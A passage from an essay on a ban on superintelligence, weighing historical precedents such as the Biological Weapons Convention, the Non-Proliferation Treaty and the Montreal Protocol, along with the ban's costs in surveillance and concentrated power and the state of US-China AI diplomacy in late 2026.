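The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban that relies on promises. It came into force in 1975 and bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined at the start and secretly enlarged its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Carlsmith attributes this deception to the lack of effective verification and sees a parallel with secret research on algorithms.

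The parallel is close, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, just as research on better medical AI can look like research on better AI in general. But Soviet scientists needed special buildings and stocks of germs, while a programmer may need only a computer and an idea, at least until she has to test it on a large scale.

Nuclear arms control is a better model for controlling chips, because enriching uranium, like making chips, requires large, specialised plants. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, lets inspectors visit declared nuclear sites. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this record as evidence that a ban on superintelligence could work, and the American attack on Iran's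 nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing one.

Both comparisons have limits. North Korea left the treaty and built its own weapons. The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would bind the strongest countries first. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous.

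The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemical companies found substitutes to sell, and members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with non-members. Supporters of containment hope limited AI could similarly substitute for advanced AI. Refrigerator buyers had little reason to care which gas their refrigerator used, but limited AI could serve as a substitute only if customers found it nearly as useful as advanced AI.

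Barnett and Scher concede that no precedent is perfect. The technologies that countries have given up mostly had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI would be enormously useful to businesses and armies right up to the point where people had to stop developing it. Carlsmith mentions a different kind of precedent, which he takes from Yudkowsky and Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. This shows that governments can make huge efforts when they feel threatened. But the Allies were fighting enemies that had attacked them, while a ban would require governments to trust their rivals.

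### What a ban would cost

A working ban could put a great deal of power in a few hands. Carlsmith fears that rival countries, unable to agree on a neutral regulator, might merge their research into a single project, or that one country might gain enough military power to impose the ban on the rest. Whoever controlled that project or military could abuse their power. Carlsmith suggests dividing control among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date is a good safeguard for a ten-year ban, but it would be awkward for a permanent one because someone would have to keep renewing the powers.

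Barnett and Scher argue that a halt many countries enforce together is less likely to produce tyranny than one the United States imposes after winning a race. They still rate the risk of tyranny as medium, while they expect a halt to reduce the other three risks they assess to low.

The ban would also need more surveillance as algorithms improved. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips to train today, and that number halved every eight months. About 1,600 chips would be enough after four years, and three would be enough after ten. At first inspectors would need to watch a few huge buildings, but eventually they would need to monitor people's offices and homes.

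Nick Bostrom described where this might lead in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He asked what could stop small groups from destroying civilisation if some future invention made them able to. One possibility was to make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, while computers watched for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officials. Bostrom did not recommend building such a system now, and he recognised that a tyrant could use it, but he thought it might be better than destruction if such an invention appeared. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident that no secret AI projects existed would require surveillance that was "extremely scary in itself".

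Democracies might also lose ground to authoritarian states if they regulate their own companies while their rivals do not, or if an international pause gives those rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith accepts that a ban could in principle stop every country from advancing, but he criticises people in AI safety for dismissing the danger to democracies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a well-verified agreement would also prevent an authoritarian state from building the AI that democracies fear. This is a good answer if the agreement holds, but a country that prepared in secret will have the advantage if it collapses.

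The collapse of a ban could also cause the sudden leap that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate for ten years, the first developer to resume could do with one chip what now takes about 33,000. Neither society nor alignment researchers would have had any experience with the systems in between. A ban that also restricted research on algorithms would make the leap smaller, but it would require extending the surveillance to researchers.

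How much these drawbacks should count against a ban depends on how pessimistic one is about alignment. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that a successful ban might lead to a permanent tyranny no better than extinction. Someone who gives alignment a 40 per cent chance should reject the ban if the chance of tyranny is above 20 per cent, while someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance should accept the ban unless the chance of tyranny is above 90 per cent. If the tyranny would be as much worse than extinction as a free future would be better, these limits fall to 10 and 45 per cent. An extreme pessimist can therefore justify very dangerous measures, which gives her a strong reason to consider whether she is mistaken.

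### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about the dangers, but neither had proposed a ban. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the two governments announced a dialogue, which would meet by November according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American statement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the term did not mean that the two countries planned to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense.

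On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord was voluntary and set no limit on how capable AI could become, so it would do little to help a ban hold. The outside auditors might still give governments some practice at checking what companies do.

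In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release but would go on competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help rivals agree on how dangerous a system is, which they would have to do before agreeing to stop building it.

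Trump was much less willing to accept limits when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that, in a speech there, he called AI almost entirely good and said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to work together on safety. Xi did not offer to stop developing advanced AI, so we can infer little from his position about whether China would join a ban.

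The day after the meeting, Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. Keeping humans in charge of weapons might make an accidental war less likely, but it would not slow the development of superintelligence.

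Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its export controls on chips. A rule announced three days before the meeting requires licences for shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. American companies are exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures, and that Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

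To enforce a ban, governments would need much of the same knowledge they need to enforce chip export controls, including who buys the chips and where they go. But the controls apply to only one side, and China has good reason to see them as an attempt to win the race. In Carlsmith's terms, they may lower China's estimate of the chance that the United States would hold back. Trump's speech does so more directly, because a government that considers AI almost entirely good has little reason to want an agreement, even one its rival would keep.
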